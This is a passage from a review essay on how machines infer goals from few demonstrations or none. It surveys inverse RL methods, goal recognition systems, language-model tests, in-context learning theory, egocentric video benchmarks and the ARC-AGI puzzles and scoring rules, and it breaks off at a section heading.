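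In *Few-Shot Task Learning through Inverse Generative Modeling*, Netanyahu and colleagues (2024) also search for a short description of the goal, but they need no rewards. They train a diffusion model on behaviours paired with text descriptions. During training, they add random noise to a recorded trajectory, and the model learns to predict that noise from the noisy trajectory, its starting state and an encoding of the description. To generate new behaviour, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step.

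Given three to five demonstrations without a description, the method freezes the model, adds noise to the demonstrations, and searches for the encoding that lets the model predict that noise best. If the model predicts the noise better with "put the square to the right of the circle" than with "put the square above the circle", the first is probably closer to what the demonstrator was doing. The method can also combine several encodings and adjust the weight of each. It can then use them to generate the behaviour from another starting state.

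Some of the new tasks combined familiar relations, such as A to the right of B and B to the right of C. For others, the method had to learn new relations, such as "diagonal to" and the arrangement of three objects in a circle, after training on single relations such as "right of" and "above". With human movement, it had to learn jumping jacks after training on actions such as walking and golf. Netanyahu and colleagues report that it learned new concepts in five domains and could generate some of them in new settings. The new task therefore need not match a description from training, but the model must already be able to generate the behaviour when given some encoding.

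### Learning a task from recordings of related tasks

Meta-IRL commonly requires an agent to practise in the environments of its training tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that this is often impractical. For example, a company might have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms but find it difficult to rebuild those rooms for practice. With their method, MPG, the agent learns from recordings of related tasks and practises only on the new task.

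MPG learns a reward with two parts. The first is a discriminator, a network that takes a demonstration of a task and one state–action pair and estimates whether an expert in that task produced the pair. It is trained on correct examples from the same task as the demonstration, and on incorrect examples from other tasks and from the robot's own attempts. The network thus learns to compare an action with whatever demonstration it receives, so it can evaluate actions in a new task.

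But a robot can end up in situations that no expert visited, for instance after it drops a block. The second part of the reward helps it recover by estimating the distance from its current state to the nearest expert-like state. With d for the discriminator's output and p for the distance, the reward for moving from s to s′ is

d(s, a) + λ(p(s) − p(s′))

In the experiments, each step away from expert-like states adds about 0.001 to p, and λ is 100, so moving one step closer adds about 0.1 to the reward. As with potential-based shaping, these changes cancel if the robot moves away and comes back, provided p has not changed, so the robot gains nothing by going in circles.

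Liu and Zhang tested MPG on a maze, a block-stacking task and seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer. The robot received between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the new task and 200 of each related task. Its starting position or the objects' positions changed between attempts, so repeating a recorded movement was seldom enough. MPG succeeded in 81.2% of attempts on average and had the highest mean success rate on eight of the nine tasks.

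| Task | MPG | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 94% | 96% |
| Block stacking | 62% | 26% |
| Drawer opening | 94% | 66% |
| Door locking | 58% | 52% |
| Door unlocking | 79% | 61% |
| Plate sliding | 64% | 36% |
| Button behind a wall | 91% | 69% |

The best single alternative across all the tasks, a form of behavioural cloning, succeeded 40.7% of the time. It chose actions by referring to a demonstration, without inferring a reward. A meta-IRL method succeeded only 11.0% of the time, but Liu and Zhang attribute this to a fixed training budget that was too small for it. The result doesn't show how well meta-IRL would do with more training.

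Some of MPG's results are uncertain because each comes from five training runs. For door locking, its 58% average has a 95% confidence interval of ±32 percentage points, so MPG may be no better than the cloning method there. The scores also depend on both inferring what counts as success and learning to achieve it, so a robot could score poorly by dropping a block even if it correctly inferred which one to stack.

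The recordings of other tasks seem to help. In most of the environments where Liu and Zhang removed them, MPG did about as well as a version that used only the distance part of the reward. Other tasks had less to add when there were 200 demonstrations of the new task. MPG then averaged 85% on five tasks, compared with 70% for three standard methods.

MPG still needs a lot of practice on the new task. The researchers say its learned reward cannot train another policy from scratch, because the reward and the policy develop together. The reward therefore lacks the transferability that led Ng and Russell to prefer rewards over policies.

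### Recognising a goal from one earlier example

If a machine only needs to tell which goal someone is pursuing, it doesn't have to learn how to reach that goal. Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, train a network to judge whether two recordings lead to the same goal. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists closer together when the goals are the same and moves them further apart when they differ. The similarity of two recordings is

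exp(−distance between their lists)

A distance of 0.2 gives a similarity of 0.82, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. To add a new goal, the system needs one recording of behaviour that leads to it. It then compares a person's behaviour with the recording for each goal on the list and chooses the goal whose recording is most similar.

Shamir and Mirsky trained one version of their network on recordings for five goals and another on recordings for 20. They tested both on sets of three to nine other goals, in grid worlds, mazes, a parking simulator and a simulated robot arm. Across these domains, accuracy ranged from 80% to 92% when the network was given a complete new recording, and from 35% to 51% when it was given only the first 30%. Guessing among five goals would be right 20% of the time.

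Earlier recognisers that train on the current goals had accuracy similar to GRAML's in most domains but took much longer to adapt. In the parking simulator, GRAML needed 36 seconds to prepare for a new set of goals, whereas a system called DRACO took ten hours to learn five goals.

In the parking and robot-arm tests, a policy trained on many goals, rather than a person, generated the one recording after someone specified the new goal. Those tests show that the network can recognise behaviour directed at a new goal, but not that it could work out an unnamed goal from one human demonstration.

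GRAIL, by contrast, trains a separate imitation policy for each goal, and these policies share no experience. Elhadad and colleagues used seven demonstrations per goal in a small grid world and 150 per goal for a robot arm. Adding a goal in the grid world takes about five seconds of training with simple behavioural cloning. Seven demonstrations can be enough there because the world is small and the system only has to distinguish between a few known goals.

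GRAIL's main advantage is that it can learn a person's habits. Elhadad and colleagues turned their park example into an experiment with two goals and a consistent preference between equally short routes. All three versions of GRAIL identified every goal after seeing 20% to 40% of the route. The comparison system scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on F₁, which accounts for both missed goals and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. But the test routes followed the same habits as the demonstrations, so the result doesn't show whether GRAIL could recognise the goals of a person with different habits.

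With six goals and routes full of unnecessary turns, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.47 given 10% of the route and 0.84 given 30%. The comparison system scored 0.31 and 0.57. GRAIL therefore handled inefficient behaviour better, but it often needed more than the first few steps to infer the goal.

One policy can also cover many goals if it receives the goal as an input. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, use this approach to infer which agents are working together and what each team is building from blocks. The same network scores every candidate goal, so no goal needs separate training. But the candidates still come from a fixed list, and the network can score only goals that its input format can describe.

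### How far can the new goal be from the training goals?

A few demonstrations can be enough when the new goal combines familiar features in a new way or falls within the range of goals covered in training. The table shows what each method receives and what it can do.

| Method | Examples of the new task | Earlier training | Test domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-IRL (Xu and colleagues) | One or a few demonstrations | Demonstrations and practice environments for many tasks | Two domains with images | Needed less data than earlier methods |
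| Success classifier (Xie and colleagues) | Five images of success | Successes and failures from many tasks | Rope, navigation, real robot arm | Provided goals for planning and reinforcement learning |
| BASIS (Abdulhai and colleagues) | From one demonstration to 10,000 | Practice on several tasks with known rewards | Fruit picking, driving | Beat other methods with under a third of the data |
| Inverse generative modelling (Netanyahu and colleagues) | Three to five demonstrations | Many behaviours with descriptions | Objects, navigation, human movement, driving, real robot arm | Learned new combinations and some new concepts |
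| MPG (Liu and Zhang) | 2 to 25 demonstrations, plus practice | 200 demonstrations of each related task | Maze, blocks, simulated robot arm | 81.2% average success |
| GRAML (Shamir and Mirsky) | One recording per goal | Recordings for 5 or 20 other goals | Grids, mazes, parking, simulated robot arm | 80% to 92% accuracy on complete recordings |
| GRAIL (Elhadad and colleagues) | 7 or 150 demonstrations per goal | None on other goals | Grid, simulated robot arm | F₁ up to 0.84 with six goals and 30% of an inefficient route |

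These scores cannot be compared directly, because some systems had to carry out the task and others only had to name it. The table also shows that a "few-shot" system can rely on a large amount of earlier data. For each robot-arm task, MPG received 2,000 demonstrations of ten other tasks. GRAML's version with five training goals used five agents, each trained for 300,000 steps, before it was given any of the new goals.

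In most of these tests, the new goals were close to the old ones. MPG had to stack a purple block on a blue one after training on recordings of purple on green, black on blue and green on white. Those recordings already showed an expert picking up the purple block and placing another block on the blue one. For opening a door or drawer, the training recordings came from a random selection of 18 tasks, which included closing a door and a drawer. In the fruit test, BASIS had practised picking individual types of fruit before it had to learn a preference between them.

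*Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of software tools and tests that explicitly separates the goals used for training from those used for testing. But both sets of goals belong to the same environment, so a new goal may be just another place in a familiar maze. Checking whether a system has memorised its training goals is a much weaker test than asking it to recognise an unfamiliar kind of goal.

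When a goal lies outside a learner's earlier experience, extra demonstrations can help only if the learner gives that goal some probability, however small. Suppose earlier tasks gave the true goal a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each demonstration favours it by 8 to 1. After four demonstrations, the odds are about 4 to 1 in its favour.

No number of demonstrations will help a learner that cannot represent the goal. BASIS keeps its features φ fixed when it learns from a new demonstrator. If those features distinguish fruit by colour but not by ripeness, no choice of weights can express a preference for ripe fruit of every colour. The learner may instead learn to prefer whichever colour was most often ripe in the demonstrations, and keep choosing it when the ripe fruit is a different colour. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks that are relevant to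 the new demonstrations.

Tests with more varied training support this account. GRAML's accuracy in the parking simulator rose with the number of training goals, and Shamir and Mirsky warn that it may not recognise goals in areas that its training recordings missed. MPG's block stacking improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not from four to eight. On a lever-pulling task, extra related tasks made almost no difference. More tasks seem to help when they add something the new goal needs, and to make little difference once the existing tasks cover it.

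Netanyahu and colleagues' tests with jumping jacks and circles go furthest beyond the training tasks, and are the best evidence here that a learner can sometimes infer a goal it has no description for. The behaviour still came from the same domain as the training data. MPG also needs related recordings from the same domain and the same robot. Liu and Zhang hope large pretrained language and vision models will eventually relax this requirement.

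## Can pretrained language and vision models recognise a goal without task training?

Large language models learn to predict text using huge collections that include recipes, repair manuals, stories and planning problems. They may therefore learn enough about what people do, and why, to recognise a goal without training on related tasks. Multimodal models, which also process images or video, might do the same from a recording of someone performing a task.

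### Choosing a goal from a list

Gusmão and colleagues tested four language models on standard goal recognition problems. Two were OpenAI's commercial models GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B, which anyone can download. Each prompt described one problem. The model had to score every candidate goal, with the scores adding up to 1, and then name the goal or goals with the highest score.

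The problems came from four planning domains. Campus problems have two possible goals and plans of about five actions. Blocks World problems have about 20 goals and plans of about 15 actions. Driverlog, where trucks deliver packages, and Dock-Worker Robots both have about seven goals, and their plans average 22 and 52 actions respectively. The researchers compared the models with the landmark-counting program of Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi. The table shows how often each recogniser's top choices included the true goal, averaged over all the problems.

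| Share of actions visible | Landmark counting | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

A recogniser can raise its score by naming several goals at once, which may explain part of GPT-OSS's large lead over the landmark-counting program when few actions are visible. With 10% of actions visible, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average, while the landmark program named 1.3. The average share of named goals that were correct was 28% for GPT-OSS and 39% for the landmark program. With every action visible, it was 94% for GPT-OSS and 89% for the landmark program.

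GPT-4o was about as accurate with 10% of the actions as with all of them. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on general knowledge of the domains and failed to combine the observations. The evidence only partly supports this, because GPT-4o did make some use of the extra actions, though badly. It named 4.1 goals on average at first and 1.8 when it had the whole plan, and the share of its named goals that were correct doubled, from 16% to 32%. Its perfect score in Campus is weak evidence that it could recognise the goal, because with one action visible it named 1.9 of the two possible goals on average and so was almost certain to include the right one.

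A clearer test would give the objects and actions meaningless names, so that a model could not draw on what usually happens in the domain. Earlier studies did this for planning and found that language models planned much worse. Gusmão and colleagues leave the equivalent test for goal recognition to future work.

The models' written explanations point to some of the causes of their errors. GPT-OSS often worked out which facts would hold after the observed actions and compared them with each goal, but it sometimes mistook a half-finished arrangement for the final one. GPT-4o's explanations often contradicted its scores. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did.

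The prompt asked the models to give their scores before explaining them, so that writing the explanation could not influence the scores. However, GPT-OSS generated between about 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. All three had to fill in the same short form, so GPT-OSS had probably reasoned at length before giving any scores. If so, the gap between the models may be due more to how long each one reasoned than to what it had learned about planning. GPT-5.4 might do much better with more reasoning.

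Qwen's scores are a poor measure of its ability to recognise goals, because it often returned an empty answer. In some problems it answered that the observed actions were impossible, because steps were missing and the prompt had not explained that the list could have gaps.

### What do examples in a prompt do?

These models had no solved examples, but a prompt can include some. If it contains "France – Paris" and "Japan – Tokyo" followed by "Brazil", a language model will usually continue with a Brazilian city. The model adapts to the examples without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. It could be learning a new task from the examples, or using them to identify a task it learned during pretraining.

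Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, developed the second account. They assume that every document in the training data has a hidden concept, such as its topic or format, which influences all of its text. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. A prompt with examples calls for the same inference. With c for a concept, the model's prediction is

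P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, c) × P(c | prompt)

where Σ adds over all the concepts. The last term is a posterior like the one in goal recognition, with a concept in place of a goal.

Paris and Tokyo are both capitals and their countries' largest cities. Suppose lists of capitals are nine times as common in the training data as lists of largest cities, and the model considers only these two concepts. It will then give "Brasília" a probability of 0.9 and "São Paulo" 0.1. A hundred more examples like "Peru – Lima" would not change these probabilities, because Lima is also both. "Australia – Canberra" would rule out largest cities, since Australia's largest city is Sydney. In each case the model already had the information about Brazil, and the examples only helped it choose which fact to give.

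Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can find the right concept given enough examples that distinguish it from other concepts, even though prompts don't read like ordinary documents. They also produced the effect in small networks trained on artificial text. But the proof covers only concepts that were in the training data, so it gives no reason to expect success on a task unlike any of them.

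Jane Pan and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested whether language models can do more than this. Suppose the examples are film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". If the labels are shuffled at random, they no longer show which reviews are positive, but the model can still recognise the task from the reviews and the label words. If each label word is instead always replaced with the same symbol, one with no obvious meaning, the labels no longer reveal the task, and the model has to learn from the examples which symbol goes with which kind of review.

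With random labels, the models did better than chance, but larger models and more examples helped little. With meaningless symbols as labels, larger models did better, and they improved with more examples. Language models can therefore learn something from a prompt as well as recognise a familiar task. The learning here was modest, because the models only had to learn new names for the distinction between good and bad reviews, which had probably appeared many times in their training data.

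### Learning what one person prefers

A person's preferences are a better test of learning from examples, because pretraining cannot reveal what a particular stranger wants. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked language models to recommend flights to simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model chose one of three flights and was then told which one the user wanted. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and a user could have any of 624 sets of preferences.

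A single choice can have several explanations. Someone who takes a four-hour direct flight for $750 over a ten-hour flight with two stops for $100 may want a short journey or may want to avoid changing planes. A later choice between a short flight with a stop and a long direct one would show which. The researchers therefore compared the models with a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly to all 624 possibilities. They measured accuracy on new sets of three flights, where a random guess would be right a third of the time.

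| Who recommends the flight | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma after training on users' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma after training on the Bayesian program's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| The Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |

Most of the eight models without task training improved little after the first round, although the best rose from 45% to 58%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five helped much. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* says that without specific training, models often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option. People did worse than the best models but learned more from the extra rounds than most of the models did.

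The program's guesses were better training material than the right answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. After one round nobody could know what the user wants, so a model trained on the right answers has to imitate an assistant with information that the conversation does not contain. The program's guesses show which flight the evidence so far supports, and how that changes with each new choice. The training also improved recommendations for hotels and for real products in an online shop, so the models had learned more than facts about flights.

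In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) fitted simple linear models that estimate, from Gemma's internal activity, what the Bayesian program would believe about a user at the same point. This worked best from the middle layers onwards. It worked better for the version trained on the program's guesses than for the version trained on true choices, and it hardly worked for the original.

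The researchers then transferred internal beliefs from the version trained on guesses to the version trained on true choices. This brought the second version's recommendations closer to the Bayesian program's, but they still matched the program less closely than the first version's did. Training on true choices had therefore left the model with less accurate beliefs and a weaker ability to act on them. The two versions also made different mistakes. When the version trained on guesses disagreed with the Bayesian program, it gave an average probability of 52% to the program's second choice and 17% to its last. For the version trained on true choices, the figures were 48% and 26%.

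Another approach uses the language model for its knowledge and leaves the Bayesian arithmetic to a program. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), GPT-4o was used with this approach to infer an agent's preferences, and the inferences had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an ideal observer. No model that relied on prompting alone had a significant correlation. Even Llama 3-8B, one of the weaker models, did far better when a program calculated the posterior.

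These results suggest that ordinary pretraining gave language models much of the knowledge they needed but not a reliable way to update their predictions from someone's choices. The models tested without task training date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Inferring flight preferences is also an unusually simple problem, with four known features and a user who never makes a mistake.

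### Recognising goals in video

A household assistant would have to infer goals from what it sees and hears. For *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recorded 348 people wearing camera glasses as they acted out 165 short scripts. In one script, a person puts something in a recycling bin and then picks up a different kind of item. The goal is to look up whether that item is recyclable. The researchers also generated calendars, messages and other app data, which in some scripts contained a clue needed to infer the goal.

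When choosing among four possible goals, people were right 93% of the time and the best model 84%. When the models had to suggest a goal themselves, their suggestions were relevant only 55% of the time. Having four options makes the task much easier, just as the list of candidates does in goal recognition. People also judged only recordings on which annotators had agreed, so they would probably score below 93% on everyday behaviour.

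*EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can recognise smaller goals without giving answer options. Its 3,014 clips last at most ten seconds and stop just before the result of an action becomes visible. A model has to describe what the person is trying to do, why that step matters to the larger activity, and what they will do next. Another language model scores the answers from 0 to 100 by comparing them with a reference answer.

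On a sample of 320 clips, people scored 70.7 and the best model scored 53.8. One reason people did not score higher is that, in about a third of the clips, they found more than one reasonable answer to the question about the next action.

Four of the models were also tested on altered videos. Three did better with a single frame from the clip's boundary than with the whole clip, and only one clearly benefited from seeing the frames in the correct order. Adding the previous 15 seconds worsened the results of three of the four. These models seem to infer goals largely from what is in the picture.

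A single picture is often enough to recognise a goal, as it was for viewers who saw a hand grasp a mug at a table laid for tea. But it isn't enough to distinguish two goals when only the earlier events differ. A hand holding a mug next to a sink suggests washing up, even if the person has just taken the mug clean from a cupboard and wants a drink of water. A model that could use that earlier movement would have good evidence of the person's goal.

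### Judging progress and controlling robots

Robot models can also guess the task from the scene without using instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model that received camera images but no instructions completed 44.6% of attempts on 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that also received instructions. The test scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the model could usually tell what to do from the objects on the table. A high success rate in familiar scenes is therefore weak evidence that a robot has understood what someone asked for or demonstrated.

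Vision-language models can also act as reward functions by judging whether a robot has finished its task. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (2026) tested this with yes-or-no questions about simulated household tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered correctly 92% of the time for main goals and 74% of the time for intermediate ones. Checking whether a goal is complete is easier than working out what the goal is, though.

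Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, had a model estimate how far along a task was in each frame of a video. They shuffled the frames first, because a model that receives them in order tends to report steady progress whatever the robot does. The prompt can include an example video with its progress marked, even one of a person doing the task. The prompt also describes the task in words, so the example mainly shows what progress looks like.

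A few robot systems use demonstrations in the prompt to decide how to move. *Instant Policy*, by Vosylius and Johns (2024), uses one or two demonstrations to produce actions for a new arrangement of objects, without changing the network's weights. Its training data came from a simulator that generated arbitrary movements around random objects, so it did not need thousands of recordings of people doing useful tasks. It learns to carry over the relation between the robot's hand and the objects, which is enough for many short tasks but not for conditional goals, such as moving the circles only if there is a triangle. The vision-language model that Zandonati and colleagues used could generate such goals as programs, but it needed a planner's scores to choose well among them.

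### Rules hidden in coloured grids

ARC puzzles test the same combination of suggesting and choosing, without a person or robot to watch. The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the first set, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each puzzle has at least two example pairs and typically three. Each grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an attempt counts only if the entire grid is right.

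In a small puzzle of this kind, the first example turns the row "red, black, black" into "black, black, red". The rule could be to mirror the row or to move the coloured cell to the right end. The second example turns "black, blue, black" into "black, black, blue". Mirroring would leave that row unchanged, so the rule must be to move the coloured cell. For the test row "green, black, black, black", the answer is "black, black, black, green".

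People find the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every puzzle. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, often combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that people take about five minutes on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it. This shows that every puzzle can be solved without training, though a typical person might not solve them all.

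The table shows that machines took much longer to make progress. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, gives the costs for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize gives the figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The 2026 scores appear in ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 page on Claude Opus 5 and in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

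| Year | System | Puzzles | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Search through hand-written operations | ARC-AGI-1 | about 20% | |
| 2024 | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | |
| 2024 | Preview of o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | $200 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | $0.49 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | $0.52 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% | |
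| 2025 | NVARC, the winning competition entry | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | $0.20 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with a refinement program | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |

In the first five years of ARC-AGI-1, larger language models and more training data did little to improve scores. These models answered without working through the problem first. ARC Prize Foundation says models used this way still did poorly on the benchmark in March 2026. We would expect this if in-context learning mostly selects familiar tasks, since each puzzle has its own rule.

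Test-time training was the first neural-network method to make a large difference. The system changes the model's weights for each new puzzle, using only that puzzle's examples. With three example pairs, it can hide one output, have the model predict it from the other two pairs, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. Rotating the grids or swapping colours produces more training examples. The model starts with general knowledge from earlier training and then specialises in a single rule.

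Reasoning models such as o3 keep their weights fixed and write out a long chain of intermediate text before answering. In that text, they can test a rule against the examples and try another if it fails. In the small puzzle above, a model might first try a mirror-image rule and reject it after checking the second pair. The amount of text varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

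A program outside the model can organise the same process by prompting the model for several candidate rules, checking each one against the example pairs, and sending the failures back for revision. One such program, from the company Poetiq, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The examples therefore serve both to suggest rules and to reject wrong ones, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from the second use.

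Some solvers have had very little general training. The Tiny Recursive Model, which repeatedly revises its own answer, has 7 million parameters and was not pretrained on text. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, which shows that a system can solve many of the original puzzles without knowledge from the internet, but only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

### How new were the puzzles?

A score of 98% would be strong evidence of few-shot inference if the rules were new to the model. ARC Prize Foundation doubts that they were, mainly because Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code without being given it. A developer could make the rules familiar by having a model invent and solve puzzles of the same type, checking the solutions automatically, and training on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough to include puzzles very similar to most of the hidden ones. The foundation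 does not claim that the test puzzles leaked.

The foundation believes that something like this has happened for both sets, intentionally or not. But the colour code shows only that the model's training data included ARC material, which has been public since 2019. It does not show how many puzzles were included or how much they helped, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure the effect. The "semi-private" puzzles used to test commercial models also carry some risk of direct leakage, because they pass through the companies' servers.

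A model that practises on related puzzles can do most of its learning before it sees the examples. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 kinds of rule and each example pair eliminates nine tenths of those that remain. Three pairs reduce 1,000 rules to about one, so the model can find the answer if the right rule was among them. A model that has never seen the rule must first construct it from simpler ideas, and the same three pairs may leave far more possibilities open.

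However, practice alone does not guarantee a high score. NVARC also trained on large numbers of artificial puzzles and used test-time training, yet it solved only 24% of ARC-AGI-2. It was a much smaller system on a tight budget, so its score does not rule out the foundation's explanation for the largest models. The result suggests that covering the range of harder puzzles takes considerable computing power, or that the larger models also reason better.

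Chollet and colleagues go further and argue that AI reasoning depends on knowledge of the subject in a way that human reasoning does not. The human results on ARC cannot establish this, because people who solve the puzzles are also combining familiar ideas. The puzzles deliberately use only ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children usually acquire before the age of four. People gained their experience from everyday life, whereas a model may have practised on puzzles made to resemble the test.

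To measure that difference, a test needs hidden tasks of a different kind from any public task. The ARC Prize Foundation now recommends such tasks to benchmark designers, and in its next test, ARC-AGI-3, the agent receives no examples.

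## Can an agent find the goal when nobody shows or states it?

People who start an unfamiliar video game without instructions usually make progress within minutes, even though nobody has shown them how to play and they don't yet know what counts as winning. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues examined how far this depends on familiar cues. They built a small platform game, told players nothing about its goals or rewards, and made versions that removed different kinds of cue. One version replaced the pictures with plain coloured blocks, so a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. Another hid which parts of the screen were objects, and another gave things of the same kind different appearances.

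People finished the original game in about two minutes, but took over 20 minutes when most of the cues were missing. Not knowing what the pictures meant slowed them down. The game also became much harder when players couldn't rely on more general expectations, such as that the screen contains separate objects and that things that look alike behave alike. Both kinds of knowledge help a player guess the goal. A player who sees a key may look for a door. A player who sees only a plain block can guess that it may be worth touching, but only if the block stands out from the background.

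Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built expectations of this kind into EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), which they described in 2021 in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. EMPA represents a game as a short program that lists the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch, and what ends the game. It starts with a prior over such programs and updates it by Bayes' rule as it plays. It plans by simulating the game under the rules it has inferred. While the rules are still uncertain, it moves toward objects whose effects it has not yet learned.

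Suppose a game contains several diamonds and a door, and a diamond disappears when the player touches it. The player might win by collecting all the diamonds or by reaching the door. An agent playing the game can test this by walking to the door first. If nothing happens, reaching the door is not enough to win. Someone watching another player would have to wait for that player to try the door.

EMPA learned about as efficiently as people on a set of 90 games, while standard deep reinforcement learning needs far more play. However, EMPA's designers gave it a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. They also supplied the language for describing games, including the forms that a win condition could take. EMPA had no written list of goals, but it could consider only goals that this language could express, and the test games used the same language.

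### Games without instructions

ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games, which it calls environments. It published 25 of them, keeps 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and reserves another 55 for a competition. According to the foundation, the private games are harder than the public ones, and few of them work the same way.

The designers left out many cues that players normally use. The games contain no letters or numbers, no pictures of real things such as keys or flowers, and no conventions such as green for "go". Each game has a four-character code instead of a name, because a name might give away the goal. Players can still use more basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act on purpose.

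Nothing in a game changes until the agent acts, so the agent can think for as long as it likes without using up an action. The first level of each game is a deliberately easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. In a game called ls20, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

The foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try the games, and about ten people tried each one. They had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game and received $5 for each game they finished, on top of a fee for the session. A game qualified only if at least two people completed all its levels the first time they saw it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means every game passed this test.

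People failed in most attempts, even on the easier public games. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. Alberto writes in the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, which does not fit these figures. OpenAI estimates from the same recordings that the average tester would have scored 48%.

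### How actions become a score

The foundation compares the agent with people separately on each level. To set the baseline, it ranks the people who completed the level by how many actions they used and takes the middle person. If there are two middle people, it takes the one who used more actions. With h for the baseline and a for the agent's number of actions, a completed level scores

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

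and an unfinished level scores 0. The game's score is an average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on, because the later levels require more understanding.

Suppose a game has five levels, and an agent completes the first three with twice as many actions as the baseline. Each of those levels scores (1/2)² = 0.25. The levels have weights of 1 through 5, which add up to 15, so the game's score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. An agent that matched the baseline on the same three levels would score 40%. Using fewer actions would not raise that score, because the foundation limits a game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the average over all games.

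The formula printed in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring rather than after, which would allow a level to score about 1.32. However, the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring documentation both give the maximum score for a level as 1.15, or 115%.

These rules date from 14 April 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the baseline before then was the second-best player out of ten, and that an agent got no credit for beating it. ARC Prize found that one lucky early choice could set a baseline that good play could not match. It says the change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

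Agents that behave very differently can get the same very low score. In a six-level game, the first level has 1/21 of the weight. An agent that completed only the first level of every such game, using three times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.5%. An agent that matched the baseline on the first level of one game in nine, and completed nothing else, would get the same score, even though it would have found a win condition in far fewer games.

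### How the first models failed

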